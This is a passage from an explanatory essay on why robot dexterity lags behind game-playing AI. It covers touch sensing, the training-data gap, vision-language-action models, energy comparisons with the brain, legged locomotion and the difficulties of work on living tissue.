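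The claim has since become less true of Figure. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a newer robot with cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that the company says can detect the weight of 3 grams. That is a force of about 0.03 N, or 1% of what each finger needs to hold the dry glass. In the company's videos, the robot takes a single pill from a medicine box, unscrews a bottle cap and pushes 5 ml out of a syringe. It also empties and refills a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes.

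This is evidence against the premise that companies are ignoring touch, but it gives little indication of how much the sensors help. Figure gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts the dishwasher video took. The dishes were plastic, so the robot could grip them too hard without breaking them. The smallest force a sensor can detect also doesn't show whether it can detect a slip in time for the robot to stop it, which the wet glass requires.

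University groups have also been trying to record touch. Brooks describes a glove from Agrawal's laboratory at MIT that holds a robot hand rigidly about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, whose touch sensors record each contact. Brooks first wrote that the glove passed these sensations to the wearer's skin, but later corrected this to say that the wearer feels only forces at the joints. He considers the device a step beyond visual data but still far from capturing what a human hand senses.

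### How far vision and position can go

Brooks's argument depends mainly on the premise that vision and movement data are not enough. Parada's experience counts against a strong version of that premise. She told Quanta Magazine that her team had been surprised "at how far you can push it" without other sensing. But she thought that even with an internet-sized collection of position data, robots would very likely need something more, and she gave the example of a person feeling the resistance of a bottle while opening it. Kuindersma goes further, saying that many of the signals needed for intelligent force control are absent from videos and human demonstrations, and that no useful autonomous humanoid will rely on position control alone.

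Russ Tedrake of MIT makes a different objection. He says today's robot hardware is exceptional and becomes "incredibly capable" when a person operates it remotely. Remote operation is also evidence about whether vision is enough, because operators usually see much more than they feel. If a person can do a job through a robot's cameras and grippers, the cameras supply enough information for that job, at least for someone who already knows how objects behave.

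The chess king is some evidence for Tedrake's view. A person steering the cheap, flexible arm could move the king, and extra practice in simulation made the policy far more successful without any change to the arm. So the hardware did not cause most of the early failures.

It is harder to know how far this extends. Operators can record only the tasks they can manage, and Holson says today's equipment makes several things difficult for them, including sensing force at the wrist and moving the fingers in finer ways than opening and closing. Brooks adds that no one has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, which is why most robot hands are still two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Tedrake's remark is also an expert's judgment, not a measurement.

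A better test would have the same person do a task by hand, by hand with numb fingers, and by operating the robot remotely, then compare the results with the robot working alone. If the person did as well through the robot as by hand, better control would be enough to make the robot dexterous. If the person became slow and clumsy when using the robot, it would need better hands or a better sense of touch, however good its control policy.

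On present evidence, Brooks is probably right about objects that are both slippery and fragile, about objects the robot can't see, and about work at human speed. These tasks require information from contact that a camera mostly misses. His argument is weaker if dexterity includes everything a careful person with numb fingers could do. That covers a good deal of housework and light assembly, and nothing in his argument rules out a robot learning those tasks from vision and position.

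Brooks also objects that companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. A robot's policy usually turns the current sensor readings directly into the next action, whereas people, he suggests, follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Johansson and Westling found something similar. Their volunteers began each lift with a grip suited to the surface they had felt last time, and changed it once their fingertips had registered the new one. The memory also passed between hands. In two people with a numb right hand, lifting a slippery object with the normal left hand made the right hand grip harder on the next lift, although the surface it touched had not changed.

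This objection seems easier to answer than the one about data. A policy can take earlier sensor readings as input along with the latest ones, so it could use what it learned from one grasp in the next. But those readings would have to include information about friction, which requires sensors that can detect it and training examples in which they did.

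## Where robots get their training data

Robots are short of training data of every kind, not only data that includes touch. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*, August 2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data for a large vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text. The largest robot dataset reported by then covered about one year.

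Goldberg took the 100,000-year figure from a post by the roboticist Kevin Black, and a rough calculation suggests that it is about right. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would cover 131 million words a year, or about 13 trillion in 100,000 years. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 17 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024. This calculation counts only text, and Goldberg says his figure does too in an interview, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

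Most text and video on the web can't teach a robot how to move. A robot's policy, the program that controls it, has to turn camera images into commands for particular motors, so the most useful recordings pair video of the scene with the position of every motor at each moment. A web page about washing up contains neither, and a film of someone washing up contains only the video.

### How long the gap would take to close

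Goldberg pointed out that robots would need 100,000 years to catch up if they collected one year of data per calendar year. That rate is unlikely to stay constant. If they collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year after that, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year. A fleet of 10,000 robots, the size a Californian robotics executive uses as an example in Hindustan Times, would need ten years if every robot recorded continuously.

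Other kinds of recording are already growing much faster. The humanoid-robot company Figure pays people to upload videos of their chores and jobs through an app described in *Introducing Index*. The app takes in 30 minutes of video a second, or 4.9 years' worth a day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years, and Figure says it is on a path to collect a hundred times as much.

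The world has about five million industrial robots, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. If they all ran and recorded around the clock, they would produce 100,000 years of data in about a week.

| How the data arrive | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year | 100,000 years |
| One year at first, doubling annually | About 17 years |
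| Figure's video uploads at 30 minutes a second | About 56 years |
| 10,000 robots recording without pause | 10 years |
| Five million industrial robots recording without pause | About a week |

The last row shows that years are a poor measure of training data. Goldberg notes that factories save little of what their robots record, partly because most of those robots repeat the same few movements. A policy trained on a million recordings of one weld would learn almost nothing about a different job. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, seems to price its cleaning service to get recordings from many different homes. Hindustan Times reports that the company's cleaners wear sensors and that the first three hours in a customer's home are free, while later visits start at $10 an hour.

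It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg expects them to need more, because he thinks training robots is much more complex. But the 100,000 years is the amount that developers happened to use, and nobody has shown that even language models need that much. A two-year-old can handle cups and blocks after less than two years of practice, though evolution had already shaped the child's brain and hands. A robot might likewise start from a model that has learned what a cup is from text and pictures, and need recordings only to learn how to pick one up.

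### Four ways to record movement

| Source | What it records | What it mostly lacks | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images and the position of every motor | Speed of collection, and usually touch | About one year in the largest dataset (August 2025) |
| Simulation | Images, motor commands and the exact state | Accurate contact between objects | 200,000 simulations at once for one Figure model |
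| Video of people | Human movement in many real places | Motor commands, forces and exact depth | Over 16 million videos uploaded to Index |
| Working robots | Images, motor positions and results of paid work | Variety of tasks | 22 years of data at Ambi Robotics |

Teleoperation records exactly the pairing of observations and actions that a policy needs, but eight hours of work give only eight hours of data, as Goldberg says in The Robot Report. Companies can collect more by hiring more operators. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. However, these rooms contain only the situations that somebody thought to build.

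Simulation can produce almost unlimited training data. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model whose balance layer was trained in 200,000 simulations at once. Even if each ran no faster than real time, together they would produce 100,000 years of experience in six months. Accurate experience is still scarce because of the simulation-to-reality gap, which is widest where hands touch objects. Simulation can still help robots learn to handle objects. Ten thousand simulated moves greatly improved the policy that moved the chess king, though the king is a rigid object on a flat board.

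Some developers now build simulators by training them on recordings. These "world models" generate an interactive video of a whole scene, so developers don't have to program each object, such as a kerb or a cupboard door. But Hindustan Times reports that world models struggle with situations outside their training data, so people still have to record those situations.

Video of people is the cheapest source of varied data. According to Figure, every 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 different objects and 116 different places. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doubts that it will help much, because it is extremely hard to recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Figure can at least tell its contributors what to film, and it discards poor, fraudulent and near-duplicate clips. It reports how fast video is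 uploaded, not how much is left after this filtering, so its usable dataset is smaller than the headline figures suggest, perhaps much smaller.

A robot's model may also need training on robot data before it can learn from such video. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models for many kinds of robot, compared how its models internally represent recordings of humans and of robots. The representations were quite different in models with little or no pretraining on robot data. They became much more similar when the company pretrained on more, and more varied, robot data, even though the human videos stayed the same. If this holds generally, video of people will add to robot recordings without replacing them. Walking around may be an exception, since it involves much less contact with objects. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that an earlier model learned to find its way through cluttered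 rooms from human video alone.

Robots can collect training data while doing work that customers pay for. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while handling over 100 million packages. He hopes that such robots will start a "data flywheel", in which data from one job improve the robot and help it learn a related one, as when Ambi's machines moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. But a robot has to be good enough to sell before it can collect data this way, and humanoids have barely started. Market Business News reports that Figure's robot worked about 1,250 hours in a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, which comes to 52 days of data, all from moving sheet-metal parts.

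### How a vision-language-action model learns and runs

A vision-language-action model combines several of these sources. Engineers usually begin with a network already trained on text and images from the web, so it can connect the word "sponge" with the look of a sponge. They train it further on recordings of robots doing many tasks, then fine-tune it, or train it a little more, on examples of the job it will do. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes the first such model, Google's RT-2 of 2023, which learned from 130,000 robot demonstrations.

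RT-2 puts out a movement as a sequence of numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper, much as a language model puts out words. It can therefore learn in much the same way. At each moment *t* of a recording, the network receives the camera images *o* and the instruction *ℓ*, and it assigns a probability to the movement *a* that the robot actually made. Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log π(a_t | o_t, ℓ)

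where the sum runs over all the moments in the recordings. If the network gives the recorded movement a probability of 10%, that moment adds 2.3 to the loss. At 80% it adds only 0.22.

When a robot only copies demonstrations, its training loss doesn't measure whether the towel ended up folded. AlphaGo Zero's loss included the result of the game, so the program could discover moves that no human had shown it. The robot has also seen few examples of how to recover from mistakes that its teachers didn't make. Some companies therefore add reinforcement learning after this training.

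To run the model, the robot sends it the latest images, carries out the movements that come back, and repeats. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion adjustable values, needed four AI chips outside the robot and gave one to three commands a second. At that rate, a hand moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 10 to 30 centimetres between commands. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, has 3.3 billion values and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a full second of movement. Smaller models respond faster, but they lose much of the general knowledge that made a language model an attractive starting point. The largest robot models in wide use today have about 15 billion values.

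Figure's Helix 02 splits the work among three layers. A slow layer interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes a summary to a faster layer. The faster layer turns the summary into motor commands, which the balance layer carries out. Engineers can therefore train each layer on the data that suit it, such as simulation data for balance.

### Two experiments on pretraining

In late 2025 Physical Intelligence tried household tasks that Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Robot Olympics", with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. The company hadn't chosen the tasks, so they are a fairer test than most demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports gold-level solutions in three events: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The robot managed silver in the other two, because its gripper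 was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules did not allow.

Most tasks took under nine hours of new recordings. On average, the policies completed 52% of attempts and 72% of the steps. Physical Intelligence then fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining, which completed none of the tasks and 9% of the steps. Both models had learned from the web, so this is good evidence that web knowledge plus a few hours of examples is not enough for a model of that kind. The company concludes that Moravec's paradox is really about sparse data, since people write down how to solve equations but not how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan.

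The test did not show that the skills carry over to new objects. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that the robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. They found the same weakness across most of the field and advise readers not to assume that a skill transfers unless a company has shown it. The robot was also about five times slower than a person.

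Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model, published in September 2026, was designed to show exactly that. The company took its robot to 30 homes around San Francisco where it had collected no data. The robot had already practised its three tasks elsewhere, but the rooms, toys, towels and bedding were new. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the rules, which were strict:

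- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all of 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, taking at most a minute per toy.
- To fold a towel, it had to bring the four corners to within an inch of one another in three minutes.
- To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both duvet corners to the top third and leave the duvet smooth, with a minute for each pillow and each side.

Partial success counted as failure, and so did any attempt in which a person stepped in for safety. For each task, Figure used one fixed version of the model in all 30 homes.

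The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to the Kommersant columnist Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An identical network with the same task training but no pretraining on Index succeeded in about 9%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A standard 95% interval for the 56% figure runs from about 52% to 61%, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because attempts in the same home resemble each other.

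The whole-task rule makes the improvement look more dramatic than it would toy by toy. If the robot tidied at its average success rate and each of 14 toys was a separate chance to fail, it would have to handle 96% of toys correctly to finish 56% of rooms, and 84% to finish 9%. Pretraining would then have cut the failure rate per toy from 16% to 4%. That fourfold reduction is still a big gain, but it is smaller than the sixfold increase in finished rooms.

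A network that starts from random values is also a weak baseline. Figure's comparison shows that pretraining on people's behaviour is much better than no pretraining, but not whether the same effort spent on robot recordings, or on text and images, would have worked as well. Unlike Helix 02, Helix 2.5 did not start from a vision-language model trained on text and images, so anything it learned about beds came from Index and the task training. Gulf News adds that the results are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed, and Figure says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

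### Does more data help predictably?

Language-model developers have spent billions on data and computing partly because of scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error will fall as it gets more of either. Figure says it has measured the first such law for transfer from people to a humanoid robot. It trained four models on nested portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and kept model size and later training the same. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting actions by a predictable amount. Figure used the smaller runs to forecast the largest run's error before training it, and the forecast was off by 0.54% of the total change in error across the range of data sizes.

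This makes it more likely that further data will help, but an eightfold range is only three doublings, and going from one year of data to 100,000 years takes about 17. The law also describes how well the model predicts movements, not how often it completes tasks such as making a bed. Small gains in prediction could lead to large gains in completed tasks, as in the toy example, or to none if the remaining failures come from something the videos didn't record, such as how slippery an object is.

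### Language models at the controls

In July 2026, there seemed little prospect of doing without robot data entirely. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of real and simulated robot bodies at Anthropic. The models could write decent programs for a robot to follow but were poor at choosing its movements directly. On LIBERO, a standard test for robot arms, the best general model completed 5.5% of the tasks, compared with 86% for MolmoAct, a specialised vision-language-action model, according to Understanding Robots.

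OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. Users connected it to robot arms and found that it could paint a recognisable Golden Gate Bridge, slice cucumbers and copy a task from a single video of a person doing it. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, found that Astra could put a block in a bowl 95% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded 5% of the time. For a while Astra also led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised models, including one from Physical Intelligence.

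Astra's failures show which data are still missing. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put the block in the bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block can be several centimetres off and still land in the bowl, but to fit the puzzle piece, the robot has to see or feel a small misalignment and correct it while the parts are touching. When someone had Astra control a walking robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds because the model was too slow.

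Astra often pauses for seconds before moving. In an earlier Robocurve test, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, a job that takes a specialised model about seven seconds. Running Astra cost about $5 per attempt in a test by the data company Toloka, described in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026).

These results weaken the data-gap argument for slow tasks that tolerate some error. Understanding Robots says that many of the tasks people tried were almost certainly not in Astra's training data, so what the model learned from text, images and computer use was enough for them. This seems to conflict with Physical Intelligence's experiment, in which a model with only web pretraining failed at every task. But those tasks were much harder than moving a block, and Astra can reason before each step and is probably hundreds of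 times larger than the models that run on robots. Small, fast models may need robot recordings because they can't store the knowledge Astra relied on or take the time to reason as it did.

### Will data solve robotics?

*Science Robotics* published Goldberg's editorial together with a debate among roboticists on whether data will solve robotics and automation. Goldberg says the field is split into two camps, with many younger researchers and many investors in the camp that favors data.

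Their case rests heavily on precedent. In "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general learning methods that use ever more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems that experts designed by hand. Physical Intelligence argues that the same should be expected in robotics, because people can't program skills they don't consciously understand. No one, for example, can explain how to hold a pencil in enough detail for a machine to do it. Recent practice also supports this side. According to Rivière and Denain, every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model. They also cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which a pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly everything.

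The engineers' side answers that robots have to be commercially useful before the data exist. Goldberg wants companies to combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as geometric motion planning and filters that clean up sensor signals. Engineers can test and repair each engineered part separately, and can often guarantee how it will behave. He says Ambi's machines use this combination, and that he has been told the same about Waymo's robotaxis. Rivière and Denain's findings on deployment fit his view. They found that the robots already in commercial use mostly do simple jobs, such as warehouse picking and delivery, where purpose-built systems work well.

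Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually win, so the two sides disagree mainly about how soon. Both also have money at stake, Goldberg through Ambi and the companies through the enormous sums they are raising to collect data.

The strongest premise behind Goldberg's timetable quickly became outdated. In August 2025, it was fair to say that teleoperation had produced one year of data, but about a year later Figure was collecting more than that every five hours. Whether this closes the gap depends on how much robots can learn from videos of people, and the only evidence so far is one company's test on three chores. Goldberg's case for engineering has held up better. Astra chooses where the gripper should go, but conventional software still calculates how to turn each joint to get it there. Engineers may write less of that software themselves, though, because language models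 are now better at programming robots than at controlling them directly.

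## Energy: brains, computers and batteries

When GPT-6 Astra steers a robot arm, the model runs in a data centre, which can draw far more power than any robot could carry. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts (W), according to *Hostages* (2026), and moves with the body. Training a system takes energy once, running it takes energy for every decision, and a robot also needs energy to move its body. A machine can use energy efficiently for one of these purposes and waste it on another. Some people cite the difference in power between brains and data centres as a reason why machines will struggle outside games, but they are mixing up these separate uses of energy.

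### Training many copies at once

*Hostages* says that training the largest networks takes megawatts of power for months. A training run that draws one megawatt for three months uses about 2.2 million kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 20 W brain uses about 3,500 kWh in its first 20 years, so the run uses as much energy as about 600 brains do in that time.

However, a company can copy a trained network into as many robots as it likes, whereas every apprentice plumber has to learn the trade from the beginning. Shared among 10,000 robots, the one-megawatt run comes to 220 kWh per robot, about a sixteenth of what the brain used. A 100-megawatt run would have to be shared among a million robots to reach the same figure. Training energy is therefore significant for a machine that exists in a few copies but minor for one that sells widely, whether it is a chess program or a robot.

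### Energy per move in Go and chess

Published estimates of the power that AlphaGo used against Lee Sedol in 2016 differ by a factor of 100. The blogger Jacques Mattheij estimated about 1,000 kilowatts (kW) for 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, although his own figure of 200 watts per processor gives only 440 kW. *AI needs power lots of it* (Malik, 2018) reports an estimate of 300 kW by Kaushik Roy of Purdue University.

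DeepMind's own figure is much lower. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows that an earlier version of AlphaGo ran on 176 graphics processors, while the version that played Lee used 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. The chart puts the power of the 48 TPUs at roughly 10 kW. This fits a table in Jouppi (2021), which lists 220 W for a first-generation TPU and its share of the server, or 10.6 kW for 48 of them. Both figures are the power the hardware was designed for, and nobody seems to have published a measurement from the match.

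AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol lasted about three and a half hours, according to Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*. If AlphaGo drew 10 kW throughout and made 100 moves, each move took 1.26 million joules. Lee's brain used about 2,500 joules per move, about 1/500 as much.

This comparison was out of date within two years. The much stronger AlphaGo Zero needed only four TPUs to play. They would draw 0.9 to 1.8 kW on Jouppi's figures, depending on the chip generation.

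Machines now use less energy than the brain to play chess. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) describes a hobbyist's test of a recent version of Stockfish on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny computer about as powerful as a 15-year-old budget phone. Under heavy load, the basic model of this computer draws at most 350 milliamps at 5 volts, or 1.75 W, according to O'Reilly's *Reviewing power supply requirements*.

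The hobbyist had no grandmaster to test it against, so he used old chess programs. One was Fritz Bahrain, which drew a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Stockfish beat it decisively while examining only 2,200 positions a second. He then slowed the little computer down and gave it 6 minutes for the game plus 4 seconds per move, while its opponent had 90 minutes plus 60 seconds per move, the sort of time a human might get. It still narrowly outplayed the opponent, a program he rated at about 2,850, close to Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882.

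Arntzenius, Hagen and Straver, in *Stockfish energy consumption analysis*, found that Stockfish's energy use is almost proportional to its running time, so multiplying power by time gives a fair estimate. The chess rows below assume games of 60 moves.

| Player | Power | Time per move | Energy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 10,000 W | 126 s | 1,260,000 J |
| Lee Sedol's brain | 20 W | 126 s | 2,500 J |
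| A chess grandmaster's brain | 20 W | 150 s | 3,000 J |
| Stockfish on the small computer, with a human's thinking time | 1.75 W | 150 s | 260 J |
| The same, slowed to about top human strength | 1.75 W | 10 s | 18 J |

The last row is the least certain because it depends on how well an old program stands in for a grandmaster. But the hobbyist isn't the only source for the result, since Stockfish's developers also describe their program as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware.

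Most of the saving came from better software. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), and Roy estimates that it used 15 kW. The small computer examines about 90,000 times fewer positions, but modern Stockfish is much better at judging them and choosing which to skip.

This comparison puts the brain at some disadvantage. A grandmaster's brain also uses its 20 W to see the board, move the pieces and keep the body alive, while Stockfish receives the exact position as input.

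### Does energy put a ceiling on machine intelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that today's kind of chip needs far too much energy for a machine to match human intelligence, let alone exceed it. They start from the premise that intelligence is the product of a very large number of computations. A machine can equal a person only by doing computation of the same complexity in the same time, and clever programs that take short cuts don't count. They then estimate the power that a superintelligence would need:

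E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E_brain | Power of one human brain | 12 W |
| f | How many times more energy computers need for the same computation | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
| G | Number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must beat | 8 billion |
| s | How far it must beat them, based on the size of human and chimpanzee brains | 3 |

The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ W, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States, which was about 1.2 × 10¹² W in 2022. A machine that had to beat only one person would still need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W, about 800 times that capacity.

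Nearly every result depends on *f*. Stiefel and Coggan derive it from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates brain tissue in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 270 kW. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many, so they scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts and compare it with the brain's 12 W. They give the ratio as 900 million, but these figures give 225 million. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue, so they multiply the ratio by 30,000. Correcting the ratio divides every result by four, but the one-person machine would still need 200 times American capacity.

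Computers keep getting more efficient, but this does little to weaken the argument if *f* is right. An 800-fold improvement requires almost ten doublings, which would take nearly 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years. Even then, the machine would need all the power in the United States.

A better reply is that *f* measures the energy needed to imitate a brain cell by cell, which may have little to do with the energy needed to do what the brain does. By the same method, a machine would need gigawatts to think like a grandmaster, even at a tiny fraction of the grandmaster's speed, yet Stockfish beats grandmasters on less than 2 W. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's exact structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation. They allow that leaving out biological detail might reduce the power needed by a factor of 1,000, but say this would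 not solve the problem. On their own figures, it would bring the one-person machine down to 9.7 × 10¹¹ W, slightly below American generating capacity. That is still an absurd amount of power for one mind, but their argument now depends on there being no further savings, and in chess the savings were far greater than a factor of 1,000.

They also accept that machines are arguably superhuman at chess, but say that chess is very different from finding one's way around the real world and manipulating it. If they are right, short cuts might exist for games but not for perception and movement. The evidence so far suggests that short cuts exist for both. Physical Intelligence's first model has 3.3 billion adjustable values, tens of thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses (the connections between neurons), and models of this kind can already wash a greasy pan. But no such model comes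 close to a person's full range of skills, so the premise could still hold for a machine that had to do everything a person can.

### Leaving the computer outside the robot

A robot can also avoid the problem by using a computer that it doesn't carry. Figure lists a 2.3 kWh battery and a five-hour running time for its Figure 03 humanoid, which means an average draw of 460 W. If the battery also had to power a typical laptop processor, which Stiefel and Coggan put at 150 W, the running time would drop to about 3.8 hours. The hardware AlphaGo used to beat Lee Sedol would empty the battery in 14 minutes. It therefore makes sense to keep the largest models in a data centre and have them send the robot instructions.

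Controlling a robot from a data centre adds delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 km away adds at least 10 milliseconds to every exchange. Radio links, network equipment and the model's own computing usually add much more. If the total is 100 milliseconds, a robot choosing which dish to pick up next can easily wait that long. But the wet glass that slipped between two robot fingers would fall 2.5 centimetres before any correction arrived.

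A lost connection is worse. An arm bolted to a bench can stop and wait, but a walking robot falls over if it stops receiving balance commands, and a robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely stop in the middle of a kitchen.

Engineers can deal with much of this by dividing the work into layers, as in Figure's Helix 02, where only the slow layer that interprets the scene could work with a long delay. If such a robot ran its slow layer on a distant computer and lost contact, it could still keep its balance, put down whatever it was holding and wait. That would be a minor nuisance in a warehouse, but a plumbing robot in a basement with no signal would have to do the whole job using only its onboard computer.

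Computers outside a robot help it decide what to do, but they help less with the quick reactions that physical skill depends on. Those reactions don't seem to need large models, though.

### What it costs to walk

Engineers compare the efficiency of walkers by their cost of transport, which is power divided by weight times speed:

cost of transport = P / (m g v)

*P* is power in watts, *m* is mass in kilograms, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *v* is speed in metres per second. The result is the energy needed to move one unit of weight one unit of distance, so lower is better. It has no units because they cancel.

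Figure lists Figure 03's mass as 61 kg and its speed as 1.2 metres a second. At 460 W, this gives

460 / (61 × 9.81 × 1.2) = 0.64

A 70 kg person walking at 1.3 metres a second uses energy from food at a rate of about 280 W, including the energy the body uses at rest. Dividing this by the person's weight times their speed gives 280 / (70 × 9.81 × 1.3), or 0.31, about half the robot's figure.

The robot's 460 W is a rough estimate, because the five hours probably include walking, standing and handling objects. If the robot stands still for much of that time, it must use more than 460 W when it walks. The 460 W also includes the power used by its computers and sensors.

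Legged machines can be much more efficient than this. A robot called Ranger walked 65 km in 31 hours on one charge, using half as much energy per kilogram per kilometre as a walking human, according to *Why animals can outrun robots*, a review by Burden, Libby and colleagues (*Science Robotics*, 2024). But Ranger's designers built it for a smooth track, and a small rock could have made it fall.

Robots are at a much greater disadvantage in storing energy. Burden and colleagues estimate that fat delivers about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery. If Figure 03's battery matched fat in useful energy per kilogram, the robot could run for more than ten days without charging.

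How much this matters depends on where the robot works. Figure says the robot can charge at 2 kW by standing on a wireless pad, so a full charge should take a little over an hour. In a house or factory it could work most of the day, and at 15 cents per kWh its electricity would cost about 7 cents an hour. A robot repairing a pipeline or searching a collapsed building has no charging pad, and every spare battery it carries adds weight that takes energy to move.

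### Better parts, worse runners

Burden and colleagues asked why animals run better than robots. They compared the two on range, agility (speed, jumping and turning) and robustness, meaning how well a runner keeps its range and agility when its body or surroundings change. Animals did better on all three. Horses keep running well as they grow to 20 times their weight as foals, and many insects can keep running after losing a leg, whereas a heavy load or damaged leg badly impairs a robot.

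They then compared the parts, to see whether animals are simply made of better ones.

| Part | Where engineering matches or leads | Where animals lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and a fuel tank refills far faster than digestion works | Stored energy: 50 times that of batteries, more than twice that of petrol engines |
| Frame | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone for its density and about 10 times as strong | More varied fine structure, which helps bones to resist cracks |
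| Actuation | Motors produce at least 10 times as much power per kilogram as muscle, with efficiency above 90% against about 30% | 2 to 5 times the turning force per kilogram of motors without gears |
| Sensing | Cameras rival eyes, and strain gauges can detect far smaller deformations | Numbers: a person has about 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors |
| Control | Network cables carry signals with at least 1,000 times less delay than nerves, after adjusting for body size | Far more neurons and connections |

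Engineers can close the gap in turning force with suitable gears and springs. It is also unclear how many neurons an animal needs for running, since some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400.

Most engineered parts therefore match or beat the biological ones, and Burden and colleagues conclude that animals owe most of their lead to how well their parts work together. As support, they imagine a runner made from the best parts of both kinds, with body fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles and fast electronic wiring. They suspect that even a simulated runner with unbreakable limbs, ideal motors and perfect information about its own state would not match the agility and robustness of real animals, which would mean that the parts are not the main problem.

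They give four reasons why integration is hard. Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, so they can't easily tell whether a design has improved. A better part can make another part worse, as when a stronger motor adds weight. Parts can also behave unexpectedly once connected. Finally, body and policy can be combined in far too many ways to try them all.

The comparison of parts is persuasive, but the researchers reached their conclusion about integration by elimination, and the crucial step is a suspicion they did not test. They also chose representative animals and robots because they found no principled way to average over such different machines and species.

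Newer running robots give the conclusion some support. In 2024 Burden and colleagues wrote that animals were faster than robots at every size. That is no longer true of people running on a road. The winning humanoid in Beijing's 2025 half-marathon averaged about 2.2 metres a second and changed batteries three times. A year later a humanoid beat the human record, which requires about 6.2 metres a second. Batteries and motors surely didn't become nearly three times as good in a year, so much of the gain probably came from better use of existing kinds of parts. But the teams may also have fitted larger motors or better cooling, and we can't tell from the race results how much each change contributed.

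Horses and ostriches are still much faster, and a race on a prepared road doesn't test robustness.

Integrating the parts may be a smaller share of the problem for hands than for legs. A robot can run with only a few sensors, but handling objects depends much more on the number and placement of touch sensors, and animals have much better touch sensors than robots do.

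## Work on living bodies

A robot learning to grip a wet glass can break a few and practise on others from the same box, but surgeons and biologists have no supply of identical spares. Living tissue also stretches, bleeds and hides what lies beneath it, and it may take months to show whether a procedure worked. The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero five things that made its practice possible, and work on living tissue at least partly lacks each of them.

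| Feature of living material | Example from surgery | What a game program has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Much of it is hidden | Fat covers a blood vessel, or blood covers the camera's view | An exact state |
| Every patient differs, and tissue deforms | An artery branches in an unusual place, or an organ changes shape when someone pulls on it | A simulator that is the real game |
| Damage is permanent | Nobody can uncut an artery | Free resets |
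| Bodies heal and cells grow at their own pace | A patient needs days or weeks to recover | Fast play |
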